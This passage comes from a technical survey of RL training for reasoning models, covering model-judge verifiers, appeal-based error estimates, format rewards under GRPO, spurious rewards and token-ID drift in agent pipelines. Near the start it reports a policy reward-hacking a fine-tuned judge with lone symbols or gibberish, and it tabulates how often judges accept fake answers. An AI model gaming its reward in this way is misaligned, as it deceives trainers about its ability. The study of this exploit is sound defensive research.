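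These rates also change during training if the policy learns what the judge will accept. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 20,000 examples to make R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. Fine-tuning raised the model's average recall on rejected answers from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73, but the fine-tuned model did worse than the original as a judge during training. After about 450 iterations on DeepscaleR, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell, and training eventually collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long gibberish.

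The best checkpoint from that run scored 55.6, hardly more than the 55.0 from the rule alone. On Skywork-OR1, the fine-tuned judge gave 55.5, compared with 58.7 for the rule. On GPQA-Diamond, it gave 35.9, below the untrained policy's 36.4.

The same experiment with xVerify-3B-Ia showed no exploitation. The difference between the training reward and GPT-4o's assessment stayed within 0.004, and accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 21.7% by step 550. Huang and colleagues call xVerify discriminative because it outputs a verdict directly, and the other judges generative because they write reasoning first. They suggest that a misleading answer can steer this reasoning, which xVerify does not produce.

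They also tested the judges with fake answers to 471 problems. The percentages show how often each judge accepted the fakes:

| Judge | Persuasive opening phrase | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Exploited in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 35.0% | 29.5% | 10.6% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.8% | Not observed |
| general-verifier | 22.1% | 5.9% | 18.1% | Not observed |
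| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | Not observed |

The results support using xVerify, but they don't isolate the effect of a direct verdict, because xVerify-3B-Ia is also larger than the other three judges and had different training data. Policies trained with two of the three generative judges didn't exploit them, although both judges accepted many of the fakes. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to find these faults, so a stronger policy or a longer run might find them. Size also helps. Qwen2.5-72B, which reasons before its verdict like the generative judges, accepted at most 1.3% of any of these three kinds of fake.

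A simple filter before the judge would stop the exploits seen in training, but not a short persuasive phrase. It could reject any answer without a letter or digit, which blocks "{", and any answer far longer than the reference, which blocks most gibberish.

### Estimating the error rate from appeals

A trainer can also use the judge on a small sample of rejections to estimate how often the rule is wrong. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, send each rejected answer to TinyV with probability q, which is 0.1 by default. They call this an appeal. If the judge overturns L of the appeals and the rule accepted P answers, the estimates are

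false negatives = L / q

false negative rate ρ = (L / q) / (L / q + P)

Suppose the rule accepts 600 of 1,024 rollouts and rejects 424. About 42 of the rejected rollouts go to appeal and the judge overturns 6, so the estimate is 60 false negatives and ρ is 60/660, or 9.1%. The method averages ρ over successive steps to reduce noise.

One way to use an estimated error rate is to rescale the rewards so that their average equals the true reward. In GRPO this has no effect, because the group-relative advantage cancels the rescaling. Cai and colleagues therefore prefer to replace the advantage itself. An accepted rollout gets the coefficient ρ and a rejected one gets ρ − 1, which are +0.09 and −0.91 in the example. If errors are random, the coefficient of a truly correct rollout averages zero:

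(1 − ρ) × ρ + ρ × (ρ − 1) = 0

The coefficient of a wrong rollout is negative on average, so the update makes wrong answers less probable and, since probabilities sum to one, correct answers more probable.

Cai and colleagues trained four models on DeepScaleR and measured average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Policy | Rule | Judge for every answer | Rule and appeals | Appeals and correction |
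|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Using the judge for every answer worked worse than using the rule for all four models. In a separate check on 500 MATH problems, the judge accepted 168 wrong answers, including an empty pair of braces, while the rule accepted none. The judge also rejected 81 correct answers, compared with 52 for the rule. The judge may have done badly partly because it didn't see the reference answer. Cai and colleagues describe its input as the problem and the model's solution, and don't mention the reference. TinyV's training always included the reference and focused on answers that a rule had rejected.

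Sending rejected answers to the judge without the correction gave worse results than the rule alone for three of the four models. This is weaker evidence against the hybrid design than it seems, because at the default setting only a tenth of rejected answers reach the judge. Most false negatives therefore remain, and two identical answers can get different rewards if only one of them is sent to the judge.

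Adding the correction beat the rule for all four models, by 1.4 to 2.4 points. With eight attempts per problem, however, it did slightly worse than the rule for two of them. The theory doesn't fully explain the gains, because the new coefficient is the ordinary reward minus a constant, and as Cai and colleagues acknowledge, subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update. If errors are random, the uncorrected reward already points the average update in the right direction.

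When all eight rollouts in a group are rejected, ordinary GRPO gives no reward gradient, but the correction gives every rollout a negative coefficient. The gains may come from dropping group normalisation rather than from the estimate of ρ. In a test with artificial errors, accuracy barely changed when the trainer used estimates between 0.1 and 0.3 for a true rate of 0.2. A run with a fixed ρ and no appeals would help show which change produces the gains.

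The judge's false positives also inflate the estimate. In the corrected run for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 9.3% of rollouts went to appeal and TinyV overturned 27.5% of those. With q at 0.1, the rule must have rejected about 93% of rollouts, and the formula gives a false negative rate of nearly 80%. Such a high rate is implausible for a mathematics rule, so TinyV probably overturned many correct rejections.

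### When to use each design

A rule alone is the best choice when answers are whole numbers or short expressions and the rule has high precision and recall on a labelled sample. It is also safer on problems that the policy seldom solves, because a judge would be given hundreds of wrong answers for each correct one it could recover. If most false negatives come from a few causes, such as the stray spaces and punctuation in Xin's audit, a programmer can fix the rule instead of adding a judge.

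A hybrid of rules and a model judge is worth using when answers contain words, units or varied notation and the policy already solves a fair share of the problems. The evidence suggests that a judge that gives its verdict directly is faster and harder to exploit. A high score on a verifier benchmark is not enough reason to choose a judge, because R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B improved on static tests and still failed in training.

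Sending every answer to a judge makes sense when no rule can reliably recognise a correct answer, as with explanations in prose. It can also help when the rule accepts wrong answers, as with the numerical tolerance that accepts 10,001 for 10,000, because a hybrid sends the judge only the answers the rule rejects. In that case, it may be better to require both the rule and the judge to accept an answer, though this produces more false negatives.

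Sampled appeals are useful even if they aren't used to correct the gradient. A developer can leave the rewards unchanged and read the rejections that the judge overturns to find out which notations the rule is missing. The judge's mistakes then waste some reading time but don't affect the policy.

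## Rewarding the format itself

A judge makes the verifier more tolerant of the policy's answers. A designer can also reward the policy for putting its answers where the parser can find them. A strict parser gives no reward for a correct answer outside the required box or tags, so a policy that rarely uses them has little to learn from. A format reward is given for a completion's layout, whether or not the answer is correct, so a policy can earn it before it can solve any problems.

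### Bonuses, gates and penalties

The best-known example comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an open reasoning model. The first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained directly from a base model with no supervised examples. The model was prompted to put its reasoning in one pair of tags and its answer in another. Its reward gave equal weight to accuracy and to format, meaning that the reasoning was inside its tags. The report says the tags make the reasoning easier to interpret and analyse. The accuracy reward, not the format reward, required mathematical answers to be in a layout the parser could read, such as a box.

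DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward therefore combined two of the three common forms. Write c for correctness and f for layout, each either 1 or 0:

- A bonus adds a fixed amount b for the right layout, so the reward is c + b × f.
- A gate gives c × f, so a correct answer in the wrong layout earns 0. Any extractor that reads only one layout is a gate, even if its designer never intended a format reward.
- A penalty subtracts a fixed amount for the wrong layout, or replaces the whole reward with a negative one.

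*T²PO* (2026), which trains agents over several turns, first uses a strict pattern to check that the output has a reasoning field followed by an action field. If the check fails, a relaxed parser takes the action from the first action field it finds, so the agent can still complete its task. The trainer then subtracts a fixed penalty from the final task reward for the layout mistake.

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so when DeepSeek later trained R1, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek accepted the loss for readability.

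### How a small bonus becomes large

A bonus of 0.1 looks too small to compete with a reward of 1 for correctness. But suppose that all eight rollouts in a group are wrong and four of them use the required tags. The rewards are four 0.1s and four zeros, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The advantages are

tagged: (0.1 − 0.05) / 0.05 = +1

untagged: (0 − 0.05) / 0.05 = −1

Four correct and four wrong answers would get the same advantages. A bonus of b = 0.01 gives the same result, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels b. Many implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, but this weakens the bonus only if b is about as small as the constant. If all eight rollouts are wrong and only one has tags, its advantage is +2.65, the same as if the verifier had accepted its wrong answer.

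Groups with no correct answers are common early in training. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time gets all eight answers wrong in 0.95^8, or 66%, of its groups. If it uses the tags half the time, nearly all of those groups contain answers both with and without tags, so the update trains only the format.

The forms differ more clearly in a mixed group. The table gives the advantages for eight rollouts, two of each kind, assuming that the parser can read untagged answers unless a gate forbids it:

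| Reward | Correct, tagged | Correct, untagged | Wrong, tagged | Wrong, untagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Bonus of 0.1 | +1.09 | +0.90 | −0.90 | −1.09 |
| Bonus of 1 | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Gate | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Gate, but 0.1 for a wrong answer in tags | +1.72 | −0.65 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| −1 without tags, otherwise correctness | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 | −0.90 |

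Here the bonus of 0.1 does what its designer probably wanted, since correctness decides the sign of the update and layout only changes its size. With a bonus of 1, the weighting used for R1-Zero, a correct answer without tags receives no more reward than a wrong answer with them. The −1 penalty is worse because it makes wrong tagged answers more probable and correct untagged ones less probable.

A gate, which rewards an answer only if it is correct and uses the required tags, never rewards a wrong answer for its layout. In the group of eight wrong answers, every reward is zero, so the rewards produce no update. However, a gate can make rewards rare. If a policy is correct 5% of the time and uses the tags 10% of the time, independently, only 0.5% of its rollouts pass the gate. About 4% of groups of eight then contain at least one rewarded rollout, compared with 34% if the parser accepts any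 layout.

Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small bonus stays small. The advantages in the all-wrong group fall from ±1 to ±0.05. In the mixed group, the bonus of 0.1 gives +0.55, +0.45, −0.45 and −0.55, so layout is worth a tenth as much as correctness in both groups. The gate gives +0.75 and −0.25. Leaving out the division doesn't fix the −1 penalty, which still gives +0.25 to a wrong tagged answer and −0.75 to a correct untagged one. It also doesn't fully protect a policy that almost never succeeds. Optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients by their recent size, so if nearly every group is all wrong, the small layout gradients can still cause sizeable updates.

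*GDPO* (2026) instead normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. Adding the rewards first can lose information. If one rollout in a group of two beats the other on format alone, the advantages are +1 and −1, and they are the same if it also wins on correctness. With separate normalisation, the second case gives +2 and −2. *GDPO* reports better convergence on both format and correctness in tool calling, and no sign of a collapse that GRPO suffered on mathematics.

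If the format bonus is normalised by itself, its weight has to multiply the normalised advantage, because normalisation turns a bonus of 0.1 into ±1. Applying a weight of 0.1 after normalisation gives ±0.1 in a group where every answer is wrong, which is close to what the designer intended.

### Training on layout alone

A small experiment of June 2026 shows how far a format reward can diverge from the task. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems with eight rollouts per problem and a limit of 512 tokens. The prompt asked for a step-by-step solution with the final answer in tags. Three runs used different rewards, and a last-number extractor measured accuracy on 50 problems before training and after 100 steps:

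| Reward | Use of tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tags only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Correctness only, lenient extraction | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| 0.7 for correctness, 0.3 for tags | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

When rewarded only for tags, the policy learned the layout almost completely within 20 steps and lost nearly all its ability to answer the problems. The combined reward improved both measures. These are single runs of a very small model, so the difference between 0.335 and 0.325 is not meaningful. The fall to 0.025 is too large to be sampling noise, but one seed is not enough to estimate how often it would happen.

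The extractor is probably not the cause either. On 500 completions, it had a precision of 0.962 and a recall of 0.914, judged against a language model's reading of the answers. That check seems to have used the untrained policy, which wrote its answers differently, but the last-number rule should work better on a policy that always tags its answer.

The experimenter suggests that once every rollout earned the format reward, the advantages went to zero and nothing protected accuracy. That may explain why accuracy never recovered, but not why it fell, since most of the fall came in the first 20 steps, while use of the tags was still rising and rewards still differed between rollouts. The policy may have learned to skip the working, because a short completion is more likely to reach its closing tag before the length limit. The prompt also contained a sample answer in tags, and copying it would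 have earned the full reward.

### Strict layouts and base models

The evidence against strict formats comes mainly from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), in which Zeng, Huang and colleagues trained ten base models on GSM8K and MATH without supervised examples. Their standard reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For two of the models, they compared it with a reward that gave −1 to any response without the required layout, such as a boxed answer.

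With the strict reward, Llama-3.1-8B soon wrote much longer responses without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B, which followed the layout from the start, did well at first, but later its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter. With the standard reward, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.6 to 22.0 for Llama and from 40.3 to 55.2 for Qwen.

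Zeng and colleagues explain that many base models can't follow a layout reliably at first, so the penalty falls on many correct attempts. The −1 row of the table above fits this account. But their comparison tested a harsh penalty that ranks a correct answer without a box below a wrong answer with one, so it is weak evidence about a bonus of 0.1. Qwen's late decline also needs another explanation, since Qwen rarely broke the rule.

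If the extractor already favours one layout, a separate bonus for it may add little, because a reward for correctness teaches that layout too. In Lyu's multiple-choice comparison, 26.6% of the base models' readable outputs contained a box, compared with 58.3% for the trained models. When Du and colleagues trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH-500, strict accuracy rose by 0.13 and lenient accuracy by 0.03, so most of the strict gain came from layout.

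The case for format rewards is stronger when the policy acts through the format. A search agent that writes its query outside the tags gets no search results, so it cannot learn that searching helps. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) gave such agents a reward of λ for a wrong answer in the right format and 1 − λ for a correct answer in the wrong format. At λ = 0.5, these two rewards are equal, as they were for R1-Zero. The format reward consistently improved the final agents, especially those trained from base models, and a larger λ made training converge faster.

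*SSRL* (2025) trains models to act as their own search engine, writing both the queries and the retrieved information from memory. Removing the format reward lowered scores on all benchmarks for both base and instruction-tuned models, and made responses drastically longer. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, by contrast, length grew out of control when the trainer imposed a format. The two papers differed in penalty, tasks and models, so neither result gives a general rule about length.

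### Why spurious rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math

The GSM8K experiment is hard to square with a set of results in which a format reward alone raised accuracy. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards that carried little or no information about correctness, and measured the gain on MATH-500:

| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct reference answers | 29.1 |
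| Incorrect reference answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Any response with a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* reports that a control rewarding only layout gave the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B an average gain of about 11% across benchmarks.

The effect of the random reward is the hardest to explain. The reward does not depend on the completion, so over many groups it should strengthen each habit as often as it weakens it. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

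*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to clipping, the part of GRPO that keeps steps small. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, often 0.2, from its value at sampling time, clipping blocks updates that would move it further in that direction. If a token's probability was 0.02 at sampling time, only downward updates get through once it rises above 0.024, so random rewards pull it back. A token that started at 0.9 cannot reach its upper limit of 1.08, but if it falls below 0.72, only upward updates get through. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most, which in Qwen2.5-Math includes reasoning in the style of code. This account requires code-style reasoning to correlate with correct answers in Qwen2.5-Math but not in the other models.

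*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues for contamination, meaning that the model's pretraining data included the test problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.60% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60%, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. On this view, random rewards help the model recall answers it already has.

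*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this by comparing benchmarks. On LiveMathBench, where the paper found no sign of memorisation, the model trained on spurious rewards improved only slightly. The same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that the small gain came from layout.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts and points instead to the strength of the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, it finds that the clipping bias is too small to carry a learning signal and that models outside the Qwen family can also gain. The paper argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over different tokens. It responds to the charge of contamination by saying that its training problems do not appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. But the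 charge concerns the test problems, and a model can still recall MATH-500 when the problems used to train it here are clean.

Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The contamination evidence is a good reason to discount gains on MATH-500, but contamination alone cannot explain gains on clean tests or in models that show no memorisation.

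The 13.8-point gain from the format reward is easier to explain than the random result, because the format reward carries information about where the policy should put its answer. The gain may also reflect a low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that much of the apparent gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was adaptation to the prompt template, and that training only raised the model to the score it already had without the template.

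In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a meaningless prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat ordinary few-shot prompting, which needs no training. A format reward can recover ability that a poor prompt had hidden, as it probably did for Qwen2.5-Math. It can also destroy ability that nothing else in the reward protects, as in the 0.5B model.

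### When to pay for layout

How much a format reward can help depends on the share of correct completions that the extractor can already read, so this share is worth measuring first. If it is above about 95%, the reward can improve almost nothing. If it is low, the prompt can ask for the layout that the model already prefers, or the extractor can accept a second layout. Either change takes less work than training and doesn't affect the advantages.

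Another option is to train the model on demonstrations before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did this for R1 with thousands of worked examples, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes the step as instilling a clean layout for the reasoning. The choice of examples matters. Zeng and colleagues gave Mistral-Small-24B 100 or 500 steps of supervised training on short solutions before reinforcement learning. Accuracy started higher than when they skipped the supervised training, but its maximum was lower, especially after 500 steps.

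A format bonus makes sense when the policy must produce the layout to act at all, or when it solves problems but almost never writes a readable answer. The bonus should be paired with a correctness reward from the first step, and the correctness check should also accept answers in other layouts while the policy is learning. A weight of about 0.1 is reasonable if the trainer doesn't divide by the standard deviation, or if it normalises each reward separately before applying the weight. With ordinary GRPO, lowering the weight barely helps in groups where every answer is wrong, so it is better to leave the bonus out of those groups or choose easier problems at the start.

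Much of the bonus cancels as the policy learns the format, because when all eight rollouts in a group use the same layout, they all receive it. But at 99% compliance, about 8% of groups still contain a rollout in the wrong layout. If the other seven answers are all right or all wrong, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, however small the bonus. A trainer can therefore set the bonus to zero once compliance stays high.

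Removing the format reward can lead the model to use the layout less if the extractor is lenient. In the GSM8K experiment, use of the tags fell from 0.390 to 0.062 when only correctness was rewarded. If the product needs the layout, the time to introduce a format gate is when the format reward is removed, since nearly every correct answer will then pass it. If the product doesn't need the layout, the designer can accept the decline and keep the lenient extractor.

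## Keeping the sampled token IDs for the training update

When a trainer receives a completion as text and has to encode it again, the resulting tokens can differ from the ones the policy sampled. This is called retokenisation drift, and it can make the trainer apply a correct reward to the wrong tokens. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post by the team behind the training framework Agent Lightning, gives the example of a policy that samples "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", which re-encoding changes to "HAV" and "ING".

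As in the earlier example of "The", a positive advantage then reinforces tokens that the policy didn't sample. Here both versions have two tokens, so every array in the trainer has the expected length and the code raises no error. If the token counts differed, the trainer might at least crash when matching tokens to their recorded probabilities.

*T1* (2026), which presents a system for training agents on terminal tasks, points out that the substitution also makes the trainer evaluate every later token after a prefix that the policy never had. The prefix's text is the same, but the network takes token IDs as input, so the probabilities it assigns to those later tokens can change.

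### Where the tokens change

Re-encoding can also change token IDs where the policy's text meets a tool's output. If the policy ends a calculation with "=" and the tool returns a number that starts with "-" or ".", encoding the two pieces together can merge the adjacent characters into one token. Dong and Qin found such merges at 19 of 8,564 boundaries in GSM8K's worked solutions.

The text of a tool call often changes too. A server that offers a chat interface parses the call into an object, then turns the object back into text when it handles the next request. Prime Intellect's *renderers* (2026), which introduces a library for formatting conversations, describes a policy that wrote `false` as an argument. The parser stored it as a Python boolean, and the next prompt contained `False`. Converting the object back to JSON can also change the spacing, reorder the fields or drop empty parameters.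 A parser that silently repairs a malformed call also changes the text.

Chat templates are another source of drift. They turn a list of messages into one string or token sequence, with markers for the user, the model and the tools. Different programs may ship different templates for the same model, and a template may write an old message differently once a new one follows it. Some templates delete reasoning that comes before the latest user message. This saves space in an ordinary conversation, but *T1* notes that some agent programs send each tool result as a user message, so each tool result triggers the deletion.

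In tests that Dong and Qin constructed, applying the template again preserved the text in only 2 of 6 cases, and writing out a tool call again preserved it in none of 9. These tests don't measure how often such changes happen in practice, but they show that checking only for alternative encodings of the same text can't rule out drift, because the text itself can change.

### A two-turn rollout in two pipelines

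In the egg problem from earlier, the policy uses a calculator to multiply 12 by 6. It writes its reasoning, R, and then the call, C, which contains `{"name":"multiply","arguments":{"a":12,"b":6}}` with no spaces. The tool returns its result, which together with the markers around it is O. The policy then writes its final answer, A.

A harness is the program that runs an agent by building its prompts and executing its tool calls. In a text-based pipeline, the rollout goes as follows:

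1. The server encodes the question as a prompt, P, and the policy samples R and C.
2. The server decodes them, parses the call and returns the message as text and an object. It does not return the token IDs.
3. The harness runs the calculator, adds the call and the result 72 to its message list, and sends the whole list back.
4. The template deletes the old reasoning, and the JSON writer adds a space after each colon and comma. The call is now C′, and the policy samples A after P, C′ and O.
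5. At the end, the trainer renders and encodes the message list again, which may also change the tokens in A.

A token-in, token-out pipeline stores the sampled IDs in a buffer. The harness decodes a copy to find the tool call but puts none of the decoded text back into the prompt, so only the tool's result needs encoding.

| | Text-based | Token-in, token-out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for the first turn | P | P |
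| Sampled in the first turn | R, C | R, C |
| Prompt for the second turn | P, C′, O | P, R, C, O |
| Sampled in the second turn | A | A |
| Sequence used for training | P, C′, O, A′ | P, R, C, O, A |
| Tokens that receive a gradient | C′, A′ | R, C, A |

The two pipelines diverge at the second prompt, before training begins. In the text-based pipeline, the first turn's reasoning gets no gradient, even though it led to the correct call. The trainer also computes the probability of the rewritten call as if the policy had made it without reasoning.

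The buffer also records which tokens came from the policy. The trainer needs this for its loss mask, which excludes the prompt and tool output from the gradient. In the text-based pipeline, the developer has to find where the policy's output starts and ends by searching for role markers, which differ between model families.

Saving the sampled IDs works only if the next prompt is controlled too. Suppose the harness sends P, C′ and O for the second turn, but the trainer later joins the saved tokens into P, R, C, O, A. The policy did sample R, C and A, but it sampled A after P, C′, O rather than after P, R, C, O. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) therefore defines token-in, token-out as requiring the trainer to evaluate exactly the sequence that the inference engine consumed and produced.

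Some training runs suggest that the choice of pipeline matters a great deal. He and Xie trained a mathematics agent based on Qwen3-8B with a Python tool. Without token-in, token-out, the reward at first rose about as fast as with it, but training collapsed before step 50. *AT²PO* (2026) compared the two pipelines on Qwen3-4B with a search tool and attributed instability mainly to drift. Neither result shows that alternative encodings alone caused the instability, because a text-based pipeline can also rewrite tool calls and delete reasoning. Re-encoding unchanged text usually alters very few tokens.

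### Adding only new messages

Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) reduces the buffer design to one rule, which is never to re-encode tokens after decoding them. The remaining difficulty is encoding a tool result with the markers the model expects. The solution is to render a dummy conversation ending in a tool call, render it again with the tool result added, and subtract the first token sequence from the second. For a Qwen2.5 model and a calculator result of 4, the difference is 18 tokens, 17 of them markers and formatting.

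The subtraction works only if the longer sequence begins with exactly the shorter one. A template with this property is prefix-preserving for tool messages:

encode(user, call, result) starts with encode(user, call)

The test needs only a few lines of code and no model. Hugging Face ran it on 19 open model families, and 18 passed. Qwen3 failed because its template writes an empty reasoning block only in the last model turn. Once a tool result is added, that turn is no longer the last, so the block disappears. A one-line change to the template fixes this by making it always write the block.

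TRL, Hugging Face's training library, uses this method. Its documentation describes one function that runs the test and another that extracts the formatting tokens by subtraction. Hugging Face also supplies patched templates for common model families.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the new tokens join correctly. In the Qwen2.5 example, the template writes a newline after the marker that ends a turn. The policy stops sampling at the marker, so it never writes the newline. Both renderings contain the newline, so the subtraction removes it. Code that appends only the difference, as the example does, therefore leaves it out. Sampling and training still use the same tokens because both use the buffer, but the layout differs slightly from the model's template. A developer should also compare a complete buffer with the template's normal output.

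*ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) applies the same rule in a separate rollout server. The server sends token IDs directly to the inference engine and stores the returned IDs and log-probabilities with each message. Earlier model turns keep their original IDs, and the server encodes only new messages, such as tool results. The trainer can then train on the finished sequence without the text. However, the agent has to run inside this server, through a handler written for its type of task.

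If a trainer has only text, it can encode the model's segments and the tool's segments separately and join the IDs. This prevents the merges after "=", but "HAVING" is entirely inside the model's segment and can still be re-encoded as "HAV" and "ING". Separate encoding is therefore an easy partial repair for old logs, but it doesn't replace saving the IDs.

### Hand-written renderers

Prime Intellect used subtraction with dummy messages before abandoning it as too fragile. Some templates depend on the whole conversation, so dummy messages can give a plausible but wrong result. Qwen3.5-style templates can also raise an error if the dummy messages don't include a user message. A truncated turn is also a problem because the policy never sampled the closing marker that should come before the next message.

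Its replacement is a renderer, a Python object written by hand for each model family. The renderer takes the previous prompt, the sampled completion and the new messages, and returns a prompt that begins with the old IDs unchanged. If the previous turn was truncated, it adds the missing closing marker and excludes that marker from the loss. If it can't extend the sequence safely, it returns nothing and the caller has to render the full conversation.

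Hugging Face objects that this requires new code and tests for every family, mostly to prevent errors that don't occur with a token buffer. It considers truncation harmless because the rollout ends when the buffer is full. That is true of a limit on the whole sequence, but many agents also have a limit for each turn and continue after reaching it, in which case the missing marker matters.

A buffer and a tested template are enough for an agent that only exchanges calls and results with tools, and they need less maintenance than a renderer. A renderer is worth the work if users reply during the rollout, if truncated turns continue, or if the server accepts only messages and the developer must reproduce its formatting.

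Neither method can undo changes made by the harness. Prime Intellect found that the coding agent opencode could repair a call to "Bash" by changing it to "bash" before sending the history back. A renderer then receives the corrected name and has no record that the policy wrote something else.

### Harnesses that send messages

Many existing agents communicate only through messages, and rewriting them to handle token IDs would take a lot of work. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the token IDs of both the prompt and the completion along with the usual text if the developer sets `return_token_ids` to true. The harness can ignore the extra fields, and a program between the harness and the server can record the exact token IDs for every call.

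This makes each call safe to train on, but the next call's prompt may not repeat the earlier tokens exactly. Agent Lightning originally trained on each call as a separate sample. In the egg example, one sample has the prompt P and the completion R, C, and the other has the prompt P, C′, O and the completion A. Each completion stays with the prompt the policy sampled it from, so the rewritten history doesn't harm the gradient.

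The drawback is repeated computation. If each of N turns adds the same number of tokens, separate samples contain 1 + 2 + ... + N turn-lengths, which is (N + 1)/2 times as many as a single sequence. In Prime Intellect's five-turn example, the trainer processes 15 turn-lengths instead of 5. For 50 turns the factor is 25.5, and the actual amount of computation may be higher because attention requires more computation as sequences grow.

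Agent Lightning v1.0 joins two calls only when the second prompt begins with the exact tokens of the first prompt and completion. Otherwise it starts a new sample. In He and colleagues' coding runs, each rollout produced 2.4 samples on average, and 36% of rollouts remained a single sample. Drift caused only some of these splits, since the harness could also cause them by summarising its history or starting subagents.

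Splitting a rollout into several samples can distort its advantage if the trainer averages rewards over samples instead of rollouts. Suppose one rollout gets a reward of 1 and is split into three samples, while another gets 0 and remains one sample. The mean reward is 0.5 over rollouts but 0.75 over samples. Using the mean over samples lowers the advantage (reward minus mean) from +0.5 to +0.25 for the successful rollout and from −0.5 to −0.75 for the failed one. He et al. recommend averaging over rollouts so that splits caused by tokenisation don't change the baseline. They found that the frameworks slime and AReaL average over samples, while verl Uni-Agent and Polar average over rollouts.

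A trainer can avoid repeated computation by storing the calls as a tree and processing each shared prefix once. Each token attends only to earlier tokens on its own branch. This gives the same result as processing the samples separately, but it requires custom attention code and complicates dividing the work among GPUs.

### Restoring the sampled tokens in the next prompt

Another approach replaces the re-encoded history with the stored tokens. He et al. object that this can train a completion after a prompt that the policy never received. Their objection applies when the history is replaced after sampling. If the server replaces it before sampling and gives the policy the restored prompt, sampling and training use the same sequence.

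The session server in *Miles v0.1* (2026) works in this second way. The harness sends its full message history on every turn, and the server compares it with its stored history. If they match, the server reuses the stored IDs and encodes only the new messages. In the egg example, the policy would receive its original call without the added spaces, even though the harness had rewritten it.

The comparison rule determines which changes the server will undo. Miles has three built-in settings:

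- The default requires the same role, text, reasoning and tool calls. A harness that omits old reasoning or changes the formatting of a call's arguments fails this comparison.
- The next setting accepts arguments with the same JSON content and different formatting, which is enough for the added spaces.
- The loosest compares only the role and the visible text. Two calls to different tools can match if neither has any text around it, so the trainer may keep a call that the agent never made.

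When histories don't match, a linear session goes back one turn or rejects the request. A branching session starts a new branch, which becomes another training sequence. Branching suits agents that summarise their history or try several continuations, but it produces more sequences to train on.

Supporting a new model family in Miles takes two checks. The first runs on a CPU, rendering a conversation as it grows and confirming that each rendering extends the previous one. The second runs the live model on a GPU, because stop tokens and tool parsers can break the sequence even when the template alone preserves it. Models without a registered family use a generic handler, and Miles warns that the handler's tokens may differ from the template's.

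When a harness deliberately rewrites its history, for example by summarising it to shorten the prompt, restoring the old tokens would undo the rewrite. Hugging Face suggests treating everything up to the last rewrite as an ordinary prompt and training only on what follows. This is simple, but a long rollout may then contribute only its last few hundred tokens. Splitting the rollout into separate samples keeps the earlier completions too, which is valid because each was sampled from its own prompt.

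The table compares the training cost with that of one continuous sequence, for a rollout of N equal turns:

| Remedy | System | Training tokens | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | Original Agent Lightning | (N + 1)/2 times | Very little |
| Joining calls with matching IDs | Agent Lightning v1.0 | 1 to (N + 1)/2 times | Little, but the number of samples varies |
| Token buffer | TRL, ProRL Agent | 1 time | Template tests, and an agent loop that keeps IDs |
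| Session server | Miles | 1 time if histories match | Two checks per model family and a comparison rule |
| Hand-written renderers | Prime Intellect | 1 time if extension succeeds | Code and tests per model family |

### Different probabilities for the same tokens

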